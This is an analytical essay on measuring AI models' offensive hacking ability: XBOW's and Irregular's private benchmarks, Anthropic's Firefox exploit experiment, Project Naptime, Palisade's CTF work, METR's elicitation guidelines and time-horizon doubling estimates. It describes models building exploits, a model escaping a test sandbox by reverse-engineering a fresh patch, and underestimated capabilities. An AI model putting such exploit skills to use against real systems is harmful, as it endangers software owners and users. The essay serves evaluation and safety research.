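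Eight days later, XBOW published a very different assessment. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that GPT-5 raised the company's internal pass rate from 55% to 79%. In a trial on real targets from HackerOne, XBOW's agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as before in the same time. It typically needed 17 steps to build a working attack, down from 24. In tests for one type of flaw, its false alarm rate fell from 18% to zero.

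de Moor and Ziegler attribute the contrast with OpenAI's results to their platform, which has tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different flaws and a coordinator that directs them. But they kept the platform the same and changed the model. The 24-point rise therefore measures how much better GPT-5 was than the models it replaced inside XBOW's scaffold. To measure what the scaffold contributed, they would have had to run GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on the same tasks.

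OpenAI and XBOW also used different baselines, with OpenAI comparing GPT-5 with o3 and XBOW comparing it with an alloy of Sonnet and Gemini. de Moor and Ziegler mention that XBOW had little success with o3, but they give no score. Showing that XBOW's platform brought out an ability that OpenAI's tests had missed would require four scores on the same tasks, for GPT-5 and o3 in each of the two scaffolds. The claim would hold if the gap between the models were much wider in XBOW's scaffold. XBOW published one of those four scores, and OpenAI's results come from different tasks, which included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs as well as websites.

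OpenAI's scoring method may also have hidden some of the improvement. For each task, it reported whether a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. If o3 solved a task a quarter of the time and GPT-5 solved it half the time, their chances of at least one success would be 97% and more than 99.9%, so they would look almost identical. The method can therefore hide gains in consistency, which was one of the main things XBOW noticed about GPT-5.

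The number of attempts also matters when a system rarely succeeds. An earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, failed one range scenario in all 16 attempts, then succeeded once when OpenAI ran it 30 times. A system that succeeds once in 30 tries on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row, so both results could reflect the same level of ability.

Irregular tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and compared it with o3. It gave the model 50 turns per challenge and tried to get the best performance it could. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular found that GPT-5 solved several challenges o3 had failed and was more successful on those both could solve.

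In the same system card, OpenAI's own tests showed little difference between the two models, while tests by Irregular, a commercial evaluator, showed an improvement. This supports the case for commercial testing better than XBOW's result does, because both sets of tests used the same baseline. It also makes the improvement look less dramatic. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular's own account describes the model as smarter than earlier ones but unreliable, because it sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to follow it.

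OpenAI warned that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or more elicitation could raise them. A smaller version of GPT-5 did better than the full reasoning version on the cyber range, which OpenAI thought was probably because the full version tended to stop sooner. This also suggests that the tests understated what the full version could do.

### Early evidence of underestimated models

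Researchers had been giving such warnings for more than a year. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some tests, a model received a program's source code and had to produce an input that would exploit a flaw or crash the program. It had to reply with the input alone, without using tools or writing out its reasoning. The models did poorly, and Meta's researchers judged them unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

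Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Their system, Project Naptime, let the same models browse the code, use a debugger and run Python, and it checked each answer automatically. It also allowed several independent attempts. On tasks involving buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

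Glazunov and Brand also repeated Meta's original test many times, so the effect of the tools can be separated from the effect of extra attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 after twenty attempts without tools and 0.71 after one attempt with them, so the tools mattered more. On a harder set of memory-corruption tasks, the tools raised the score for a single attempt only from 0.32 to 0.36. With twenty attempts, the scores were 0.42 without tools and 0.76 with them.

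But the 0.76 was too high, because some of those tasks had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. Later papers on underestimated models still quote 0.76.

The benefit of tools depended on the model here too. With twenty attempts at the buffer-overflow tasks, tools raised the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21. The instructions were a major obstacle for another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding one sentence that told it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its best score from 0.26 to 0.72.

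Project Zero also obtained a result outside the benchmark. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how Naptime's successor used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite in time for a fix before release.

Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found a similar gap on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level tasks. Their paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), reports a score of 95%, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier work. They used simple methods: they let the model reason before each action, added common tools, and allowed 30 turns and five attempts.

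Turtayev and colleagues solved nine more tasks than the earlier system, a smaller gain than the comparison with 72% suggests. They solved 81 of 85 tasks after leaving out 15 that they considered unsolvable in their setup, while the earlier system had solved 72 of all 100. Their own tests of GPT-4o are a fairer measure of elicitation. The model solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt with a basic scaffold, and 79 with the improved scaffold and five attempts.

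Contamination may account for some of the successes. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which may mean the tasks were easy. But the agent also sometimes submitted a flag from another task.

In March 2025 Palisade invited outsiders to do the elicitation in a contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prize money, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty so that Palisade's existing agent would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14, so the challenges were easier than planned, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four came from a team that had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another was a standard version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding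 assistant, with instructions for CTF tasks.

In a larger competition later that month, the 500-hour scaffold did outscore Palisade's Claude Code, solving 20 of 62 challenges to its 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its setup to do, and that limitation tells us very little about the model's ability to hack.

Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for hacking, and none of them competed, although one it hadn't invited did. Petrov and Volkov had expected the publicity to attract such companies. They suggest that these companies didn't need a public test because they already had customers or could prove themselves through bug-bounty rankings.

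METR (2024) had published guidelines for handling failures like the one in Palisade's setup. They distinguish "spurious" failures from real ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works across many tasks, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses to help. METR advises testers to correct these failures or count the attempt as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR advises testers to try to overcome such failures on practice tasks, then count any that remain in the final test against the model.

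Under METR's guidelines, testers would finish by declaring that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to improve it. METR designed these guidelines for general autonomous abilities rather than hacking, and described them as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tested in a full evaluation.

METR's own experiment from the same month had a less dramatic result. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, very few of them about hacking. OpenAI's further training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, had raised the success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

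These findings are compatible because Project Naptime and Palisade began with very restrictive tests, which left a lot of room for improvement. METR began with a trained model in a working scaffold, as Dhakal and colleagues did with Codex, and in both cases more scaffolding added less than 10 points. A large gain from elicitation may therefore mostly reflect how poor the original test was.

### What has changed since

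Ordinary coding agents now include much of what Project Naptime had to build, such as the ability to run code and learn from the output. Some evaluators get respectable scores without a special scaffold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI developer Reflection, gives results from Irregular's hacking tests, which used Reflection's general-purpose scaffold. That scaffold was not tuned for security, so a specialised one might have produced a higher score.

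Limiting effort now leads evaluators to underestimate models more than it used to. In METR's 2024 experiment, agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task, but recent models can make use of far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On AISI's own suite of hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. The latest models improved further with budgets above 100 million. AISI's time-horizon estimates cap usage at 2.5 million tokens, so they leave out those successes.

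## Repeated tests kept by companies: XBOW, Irregular and the AI labs

Some companies run each new model on the same targets, with a similar scaffold and a fixed limit on effort. Fewer things change between results, which removes much of the attribution problem. These repeated tests are the best evidence that companies produce more than snapshots, although the main published series all have gaps or breaks.

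### XBOW's frozen applications

XBOW tests models on frozen open-source applications, each containing a vulnerability that the company found in its earlier work. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* that XBOW uses the same set of applications to test "every model we've ever considered".

For each task, the agent gets up to 80 actions. An action is typically a shell command or a Python script, which can use XBOW's own attack tools. The agent passes only if it exploits the flaw and XBOW's system validates the attack, so correctly guessing where the flaw lies is not enough. Some attempts would succeed if allowed more than 80 actions, but Ziegler found it more efficient to start again with a fresh agent that hadn't built up false assumptions.

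XBOW gave pass rates in 2025 and miss rates in 2026. The table converts them all to the share of tasks passed.

| Published | Model or alloy | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 25% |
| Mid-2025 | Alloy of Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Mid-2025 | Alloy of Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 79% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5 | 60% |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 82% |
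| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | about 90% |

The April figures come from Ziegler's *GPT-5.5* (2026). The last row is calculated from Ziegler's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026), which reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. That gives a miss rate of about 10% if Opus 4.6 still missed 18%.

In the August 2025 post, XBOW, which sells penetration tests, charted its agent's success rate over time, and de Moor and Ziegler concluded from the chart that progress was speeding up. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reads the chart's single-model points as roughly 25% for Sonnet 3.7, 32% for Gemini 2.5, 45% for Sonnet 4.0 and just under 60% for Opus 4.1. These readings are approximate, since Kellogg puts GPT-5 at about 85% rather than 79%. They still help with the attribution problem, because they show that the success rate tripled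 even without alloys, though improvements to XBOW's platform between the tests may account for part of the rise.

Percentages understate some of the progress near the top of the scale. Ziegler prefers odds, meaning the hit rate divided by the miss rate. In April 2026 the odds of finding a vulnerability were 1.5 to 1 for GPT-5, about 4.6 to 1 for Opus 4.6 and 9 to 1 for GPT-5.5. The rise from 82% for Opus 4.6 to 90% for GPT-5.5 nearly doubles the odds.

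### Breaks in XBOW's series

XBOW reported that GPT-5 passed 79% of the tasks in one post and 60% in another. It didn't explain the difference in its posts from April to June 2026. The most likely reason is a harder set of tasks. XBOW had already made such a change by mid-2025, when Ziegler wrote that the original set was mostly no longer useful because the agent had become too good at it, and that the company had gathered harder examples. Fewer attempts per task or less access to source code could also have lowered GPT-5's score, while a better platform would have raised it.

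On the April 2026 tasks, GPT-5 scored 60% and Opus 4.6 scored 82%. Joining the published numbers across the break would hide most of this gain, because it would compare Opus 4.6's 82% with the 79% GPT-5 scored on the other side. XBOW tested GPT-5 on both sides of the break, so that model's scores could be used to link the two sets of results.

The limit of 80 actions caused a different problem with Opus 4.7. When XBOW compared models after the same number of actions, Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models. This was because Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 tended to take small, targeted steps. With the same number of tokens, Opus 4.7 got further than Opus 4.6, and it also solved more tasks in the same execution time.

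XBOW responded by trying a prompt that told the model about the limit and asked it to take more ambitious steps. That makes sense for a company that wants the best results from each model, but it changes the test. When Ziegler published the Mythos Preview results a month later, he left Opus 4.7 out of the main chart because counting actions was a poor way to measure it.

The same limit may have raised GPT-5's score. De Moor and Ziegler had noticed that it packed long sequences of commands into a single action, which most other models did not. Part of its jump from 55% to 79% could therefore come from doing more work per action. Mythos Preview's rank also depends on the unit of comparison. It was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 by number of actions and far ahead by tokens, but it was no longer the best choice once Ziegler adjusted for estimated running costs.

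The version of the test that includes source code can no longer measure improvement. Ziegler writes that GPT-5.5 "effectively killed our benchmark" in that setting. Even without the source code, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 had done with it.

XBOW's way of selecting tasks made saturation likely from the start. If XBOW had to find a vulnerability before adding it to the set, then some earlier version of its system, perhaps with help from staff, could already find it. The test can show whether a new model misses fewer of these known vulnerabilities, but not how many it would find that every earlier system missed, which may be where the newest models differ most. The vulnerabilities may also have become public since XBOW found them, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

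XBOW doesn't say in its posts how many tasks the set contains, so readers can't work out the margin of error. With one attempt at each task, the 8-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could plausibly be due to chance if there were 100 tasks, but almost certainly not if there were 400. The 30-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would be convincing in either case.

XBOW's comparisons within a single post meet most of the conditions for a trend, because they use the same tasks, a stated limit on effort and, as far as readers can tell, the same platform. Comparisons across posts meet far fewer of these conditions, and the posts don't give enough detail for an outsider to correct for the differences.

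### Irregular's private suites

Irregular has tested successive OpenAI models on two private suites. Its Atomic Tasks are self-contained challenges in network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evading detection by security tools. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the firm builds a scenario. Its staff study a real attack and identify the attacker's decisions and obstacles. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible steps and what each requires. They then build a new simulated organisation to match. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings from which it must extract login details. Monitoring tools react to what the model does.

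Irregular doesn't release the scenarios, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks have stayed the same from one model to the next.

The percentages below are average success rates on Atomic Tasks.

| Model | Networks | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | None solved |
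| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | Number not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 solved; average 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the GPT-6 Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% | Average 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 solved; average 59% |

Models have clearly improved at whole operations. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reported that the model had the individual skills but couldn't reliably combine them, and it solved no scenarios. A few models later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in more than half of its attempts. The early scores of zero may slightly understate what was possible, since Irregular noted that another scaffold or more elicitation might be needed to find the model's upper limit.

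Performance on evasion has barely changed. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved every medium and hard Atomic Task at least once, so the tasks are possible, but the models can't solve them consistently. This lack of progress is valuable for a forecaster to know about, and it is easy to miss in separate announcements about impressive new abilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, and its scores on Atomic Tasks are four to six points lower the second time. Irregular doesn't explain why. The cause could be ordinary variation between runs, a different scaffold or a change in the tasks; the number of scenarios fell from 11 to 10. Differences of a few points between models are therefore too small to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls the model slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, but the Atomic Task scores alone wouldn't support that. This kind of drift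 is much too small to explain the rise from 27% to 59% on scenarios.

The scaffold also changed between tests. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex used OpenAI's Codex software, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run. Irregular compared the results with those of two earlier models that it had run in its own agent. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 7 points higher on networks and 8 points lower on vulnerability research than GPT-5.2-Codex, and either difference could have come from the scaffold. Irregular judged the models to be about equally capable.

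Other details are missing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers the same two suites, and its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4, without giving either number. GPT-5.5's scores on Atomic Tasks became public only as a baseline for the next model. The reports on the models in the table omit token budgets, margins of error and the number of attempts per task. Solving a task at least once is less impressive when a model has had many attempts.

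These results can't be added directly to the 18-month curve for Atomic Tasks that Irregular published in 2025. Irregular sorted those tasks by difficulty and averaged the leading models' scores at each date. The later reports sort tasks by subject and give a score for each model. Outsiders don't have the data to put both on one scale, though Irregular presumably does.

In November 2026 another developer, Reflection, reported running 50 of Irregular's tasks on its own model, Beam, and on several others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the two strongest models solved 31 each and the weakest solved 6. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy tasks, but none solved more than 6 of the 14 hard ones. This is a good comparison of models at one time, because they were given the same tasks. It doesn't add a point to the series for OpenAI's models, because Reflection used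 a different mix of tasks and its own scaffold.

### Anthropic's Firefox experiment

Anthropic produced perhaps the most striking result from a repeated test. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then tested whether the model could turn those flaws into working attacks that read and wrote a file on the target computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

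Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report 181 working exploits in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In 29 more cases the model took an important step towards an exploit by gaining control of the processor's registers, the small stores of data that a program works with.

Both models attacked the same old flaws, so Mozilla's repairs didn't affect the comparison. The simplified test environment lacked some of the browser's usual protections, including the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. The results therefore overstate what both models could do to a real Firefox user. Anthropic also turned the experiment into a standard test. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of that test, the model being tested starts with 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered, so the test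 measures its ability to exploit flaws but not to find them.

The two counts can't be turned into success rates, because Carlini and colleagues don't state how many attempts Mythos Preview had. Even with equal numbers of attempts, the ninetyfold ratio between the counts would be a poor measure of progress. Suppose each model had 300 attempts, giving success rates of 0.7% and 60%. If an exploit takes five steps and the model must get all of them right, those rates correspond to success at each step of about 37% and 90%, which is a big improvement but far less than ninetyfold.

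Results from two models can show a jump but not a steady pace. Another Anthropic test could provide more data points. Carlini and colleagues write that the company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that feeds software random inputs to expose bugs. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

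Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. Unlike a simple pass or fail, a graded scale separates models that both fail to gain full control, so it can show progress before the first complete success. But if Anthropic updates the projects between runs, the scores will also reflect the repair of old bugs.

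Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview mostly saturated Anthropic's benchmarks, so they turned to searching real software for unknown vulnerabilities. They also worried that the model might be relying on memory. When asked to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published instructions for doing so. Testing with unknown flaws avoids that problem but brings back the difficulties of counting bugs in live software. Anthropic's best evidence about its newest model was therefore harder to compare with later results than the results of its older tests had been.

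OpenAI responded to saturation by staying closer to a fixed test. Its safety documents repeat the same kinds of test, and the one published for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 again covers CTF tasks and a cyber range. OpenAI also used a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. The recent bugs may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Continuing the series would require scores on the new version for older models whose training ended before the bugs became public.

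### Unknown bugs as a repeated test

Irregular has tried to get comparable results while keeping the realism of live software. *FrontierCyber* argues that unplanned discoveries of new bugs are "limited as evidence of capability gains over time", because they depend on timing, the choice of target and luck. The benchmark gives a model a real system, such as a phone or a database, with a fixed goal and a fixed starting position. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the model must find its own way in, and a hidden string confirms that it reached the goal.

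The targets still change as developers update them, so Irregular records the exact version of every challenge. Models should be compared only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. For example, Irregular says a June run of one model can't be compared with a September run of another, because the challenges could have become easier in between.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes illustrates the problem. The model had to run code outside a sandbox. Searching the software's public repository, it found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't yet include the fix, so the model worked out which flaw it corrected and built an attack on that flaw. A model tested a day earlier would not have had that clue.

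GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in its original report, or just under 10%. In the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, it solved 34 of 226, or 15%, while GPT-6 Astra solved 38%. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's original one would suggest a fourfold improvement, but the matched comparison shows a factor of two and a half. Irregular's rule prevents that mistake, but it also makes FrontierCyber a chain of paired comparisons rather than one continuous scale.

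The difficulty ratings don't yet provide such a scale either. Irregular estimates in advance how hard each challenge will be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the ratings hardly predicted its results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, but more of the hard ones (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any challenge in the top band. Using these bands to say that a model has moved up a level would be risky.

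### Publicity and accurate numbers

XBOW has a commercial interest in reporting good results, because it sells a platform that works with models from different companies, and each impressive new model gives customers another reason to buy it. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, announced that GPT-5.5 was available to customers and repeated the April results as a 75% reduction in missed vulnerabilities. The figure is correct, since the miss rate fell from 40% to 10%, but the post gives only the reductions, not the rates. XBOW also got early access to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and a company might fear losing such access if it published harsh reviews.

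The choice of models is a more serious problem for a trend. XBOW's list of posts on the subject, *AI Evaluation*, has none devoted to a single new model between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.7 in April 2026. For its mid-year report, XBOW evaluated many models but concentrated on the strongest in each price range. Readers therefore learn less about models that disappointed. This matters little for a curve of the best available models, which would exclude them anyway, but it makes it harder to tell how often a new release brings no progress.

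XBOW also needs accurate results for its own use, because it assigns different models to different jobs. It doesn't use Opus 4.6 to log in to websites, for example, because the model clicked the right spot on a web page only 54.5% of the time. XBOW published that number and noted that recent Opus models had been getting worse at the task. It also reported that Mythos Preview was less accurate than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a command was safe to run on a customer's site (77.8% versus 81.2%). A company that only wanted to advertise new models would have had no reason to publish these results.

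Other companies publish disappointing scores too. Irregular tests OpenAI's models in cooperation with OpenAI, yet it reported no clear improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex and only a slight one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Endor Labs, a security company, ranks AI coding systems on 200 tasks that involve fixing vulnerabilities. The day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Compagna (2026) reported that the model ranked mid-table, with 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for security. However, this series measures repair rather than hacking, and a low score for a famous model attracts readers, which gives a vendor a reason to publish it.

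Commercially, XBOW needs accurate results mainly to know which model is best now, so it can replace its tasks whenever they become too easy and retest only the models it might still use. It has no similar need to know how far the best model of 2026 is ahead of the best of 2024, so a break in the series matters little to it. It did retest GPT-5 in April 2026, perhaps because an old model makes a new one look better. The desire for publicity can therefore help to preserve a trend, provided that the company publishes the old model's new score and explains why it changed.

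## Fixed task suites and the doubling times drawn from them

XBOW's and Irregular's percentages apply only to their own tasks. In 2025 METR gave software tasks a common unit of difficulty, the time a human professional needs to complete them. Researchers applied the same method to hacking tasks to estimate the doubling times for AI hacking.

### From test results to a doubling time

A time-horizon study starts with a collection of tasks that range from very short to very long. METR's original collection had 170 tasks from three sets, according to *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people. The sets cover single computer operations, software engineering and AI research. Researchers time professionals doing the tasks, or experts estimate how long the tasks would take. Each model then attempts every task, preferably several times.

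Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that describes this decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms make every doubling of task length count as an equal step. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

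Suppose a model has a 50% horizon, h, of 60 minutes and b is 0.7. On the curve, its chance of success is then 67% on a 30-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which that chance is 80%, is about 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/b). If b were 1.4, the same model would have an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, because its chance of success would fall more steeply as tasks got longer.

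The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, h = h₀ × 2^(d/T), where h₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of months since then and T is the doubling time. The fit excludes models that were not among the best when they came out.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this is an application of item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to place students and questions on one scale. Exam designers normally work out a question's difficulty from students' answers, but METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, which makes the results easy to understand. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of four minutes on METR's software tasks.

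Horizons are also easy to misunderstand. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or work on it for two days and fail.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that this mostly holds for METR's collection, which has since grown to 228 tasks, but with a noticeable kink in the relationship for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. As models' horizons pass through that range, progress could seem to speed up or slow down because of the choice of tasks.

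A single model's horizon is also imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes, but gave a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which spans more than two doublings. The trend can be more precise than the individual horizons because some errors affect every model in the same way. If the long tasks are unusually easy for AI, for example, all the horizons will be too high, but the doubling time may barely change.

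### Three series for hacking

Peters, a software engineer rather than a security specialist, made the first estimate for hacking and paid for the tests himself. His five benchmarks contained 552 tasks, ranging from recalling a terminal command to a CTF challenge that had taken the first successful team 25 hours. He fitted the trend to seven models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, reaching six minutes for the best models.

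Peters could afford only one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls for each CTF challenge. Luck therefore affected the results a lot, which may be why o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3. He had actual solving times for only one of the benchmarks, the 40 tasks of Cybench, and estimated most of the other times with the help of an AI model.

Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, credits two grants with funding his move into AI safety and leading to Lyptus Research. Lyptus Research's larger 2026 study used 291 tasks. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes its main result, a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from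 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, each given two million tokens per task.

AISI has its own suite of "narrow cyber tasks," self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. More than a third of the task times come from human experts completing the tasks, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI reports 80% horizons, a stricter standard than the 50% that Peters and Lyptus Research used. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covers the period since AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

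The last column of the table shows how much the horizon would grow if each rate held for two years.

| Series | Models covered | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 28-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
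| AISI, November 2025 | Start date not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| METR's software tasks, fitted by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 52-fold |

Estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, even though different groups made them with different tasks and success levels. That is decent evidence that horizons were doubling roughly every four to six months. Estimates with earlier starting dates vary much more, so the doubling time depends heavily on the period covered. Lyptus Research's estimate falls from 9.8 to 5.7 months when it excludes models released before 2024. AISI describes the drop in its estimate from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but a later starting date may account for part of the drop.

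### Whose time sets the scale

Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months for the period since 2019, while Lyptus Research estimated 9.8 months for the same period. Lyptus Research's other figure, 5.7 months, is close to Peters' estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it covers a different period.

Different estimates of how long the tasks take humans probably explain much of that change. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives the range of times for each benchmark. Peters' times for Cybench ran from two minutes to 25 hours, a 750-fold spread, while the new study's run from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, a tenfold spread. The shortest times for InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school-level challenges, rose from 10 seconds to 4.5 minutes. Some of this may come from using fewer tasks. But if the easy tasks take longer than Peters thought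 and the hard ones take less time, the same improvement in the models amounts to fewer doublings, so each doubling takes longer.

An error that changes all the task times by the same factor would do less harm. If every task takes three times as long as the researchers think, every horizon is three times too short, but the doubling time stays the same. The accuracy of the doubling time depends on whether the researchers have the ratio of long task times to short ones right.

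A uniform error matters to anyone who cares about the level. Petrov and Volkov applied METR's method to Cyber Apocalypse, a hacking competition in March 2025 in which almost 4,000 human teams solved at least one challenge. They found that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. Peters' figure for the best models three months later was six minutes. The estimates differ tenfold because Peters based his scale on how quickly elite teams produced the first solution, and many of his tasks were different.

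Timing experts is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes. But *BRIDGE* left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because their difficulty couldn't be estimated reliably. The method can therefore fill in missing times for tasks within reach of current models, but not for the very hard tasks that a long-running series needs.

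### A projection from 16 minutes

Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one hour is a 3.75-fold increase, or about 1.9 doublings (log₂ 3.75). That takes about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and about 15 months if it doubles every 8.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so the horizon would reach one hour around the end of June 2026 at the faster rate and in early January 2027 at the slower one. By 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would have been about 40 minutes at the faster rate and 28 minutes at the slower one.

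AISI's suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. By contrast, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would solve an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time if b were 0.7.

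The example somewhat exaggerates the surprise. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for hacking when it came out (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as below the frontier), so the trend for the best models must have started higher. But AISI also compared the two new models with its fitted trend and found them well above it.

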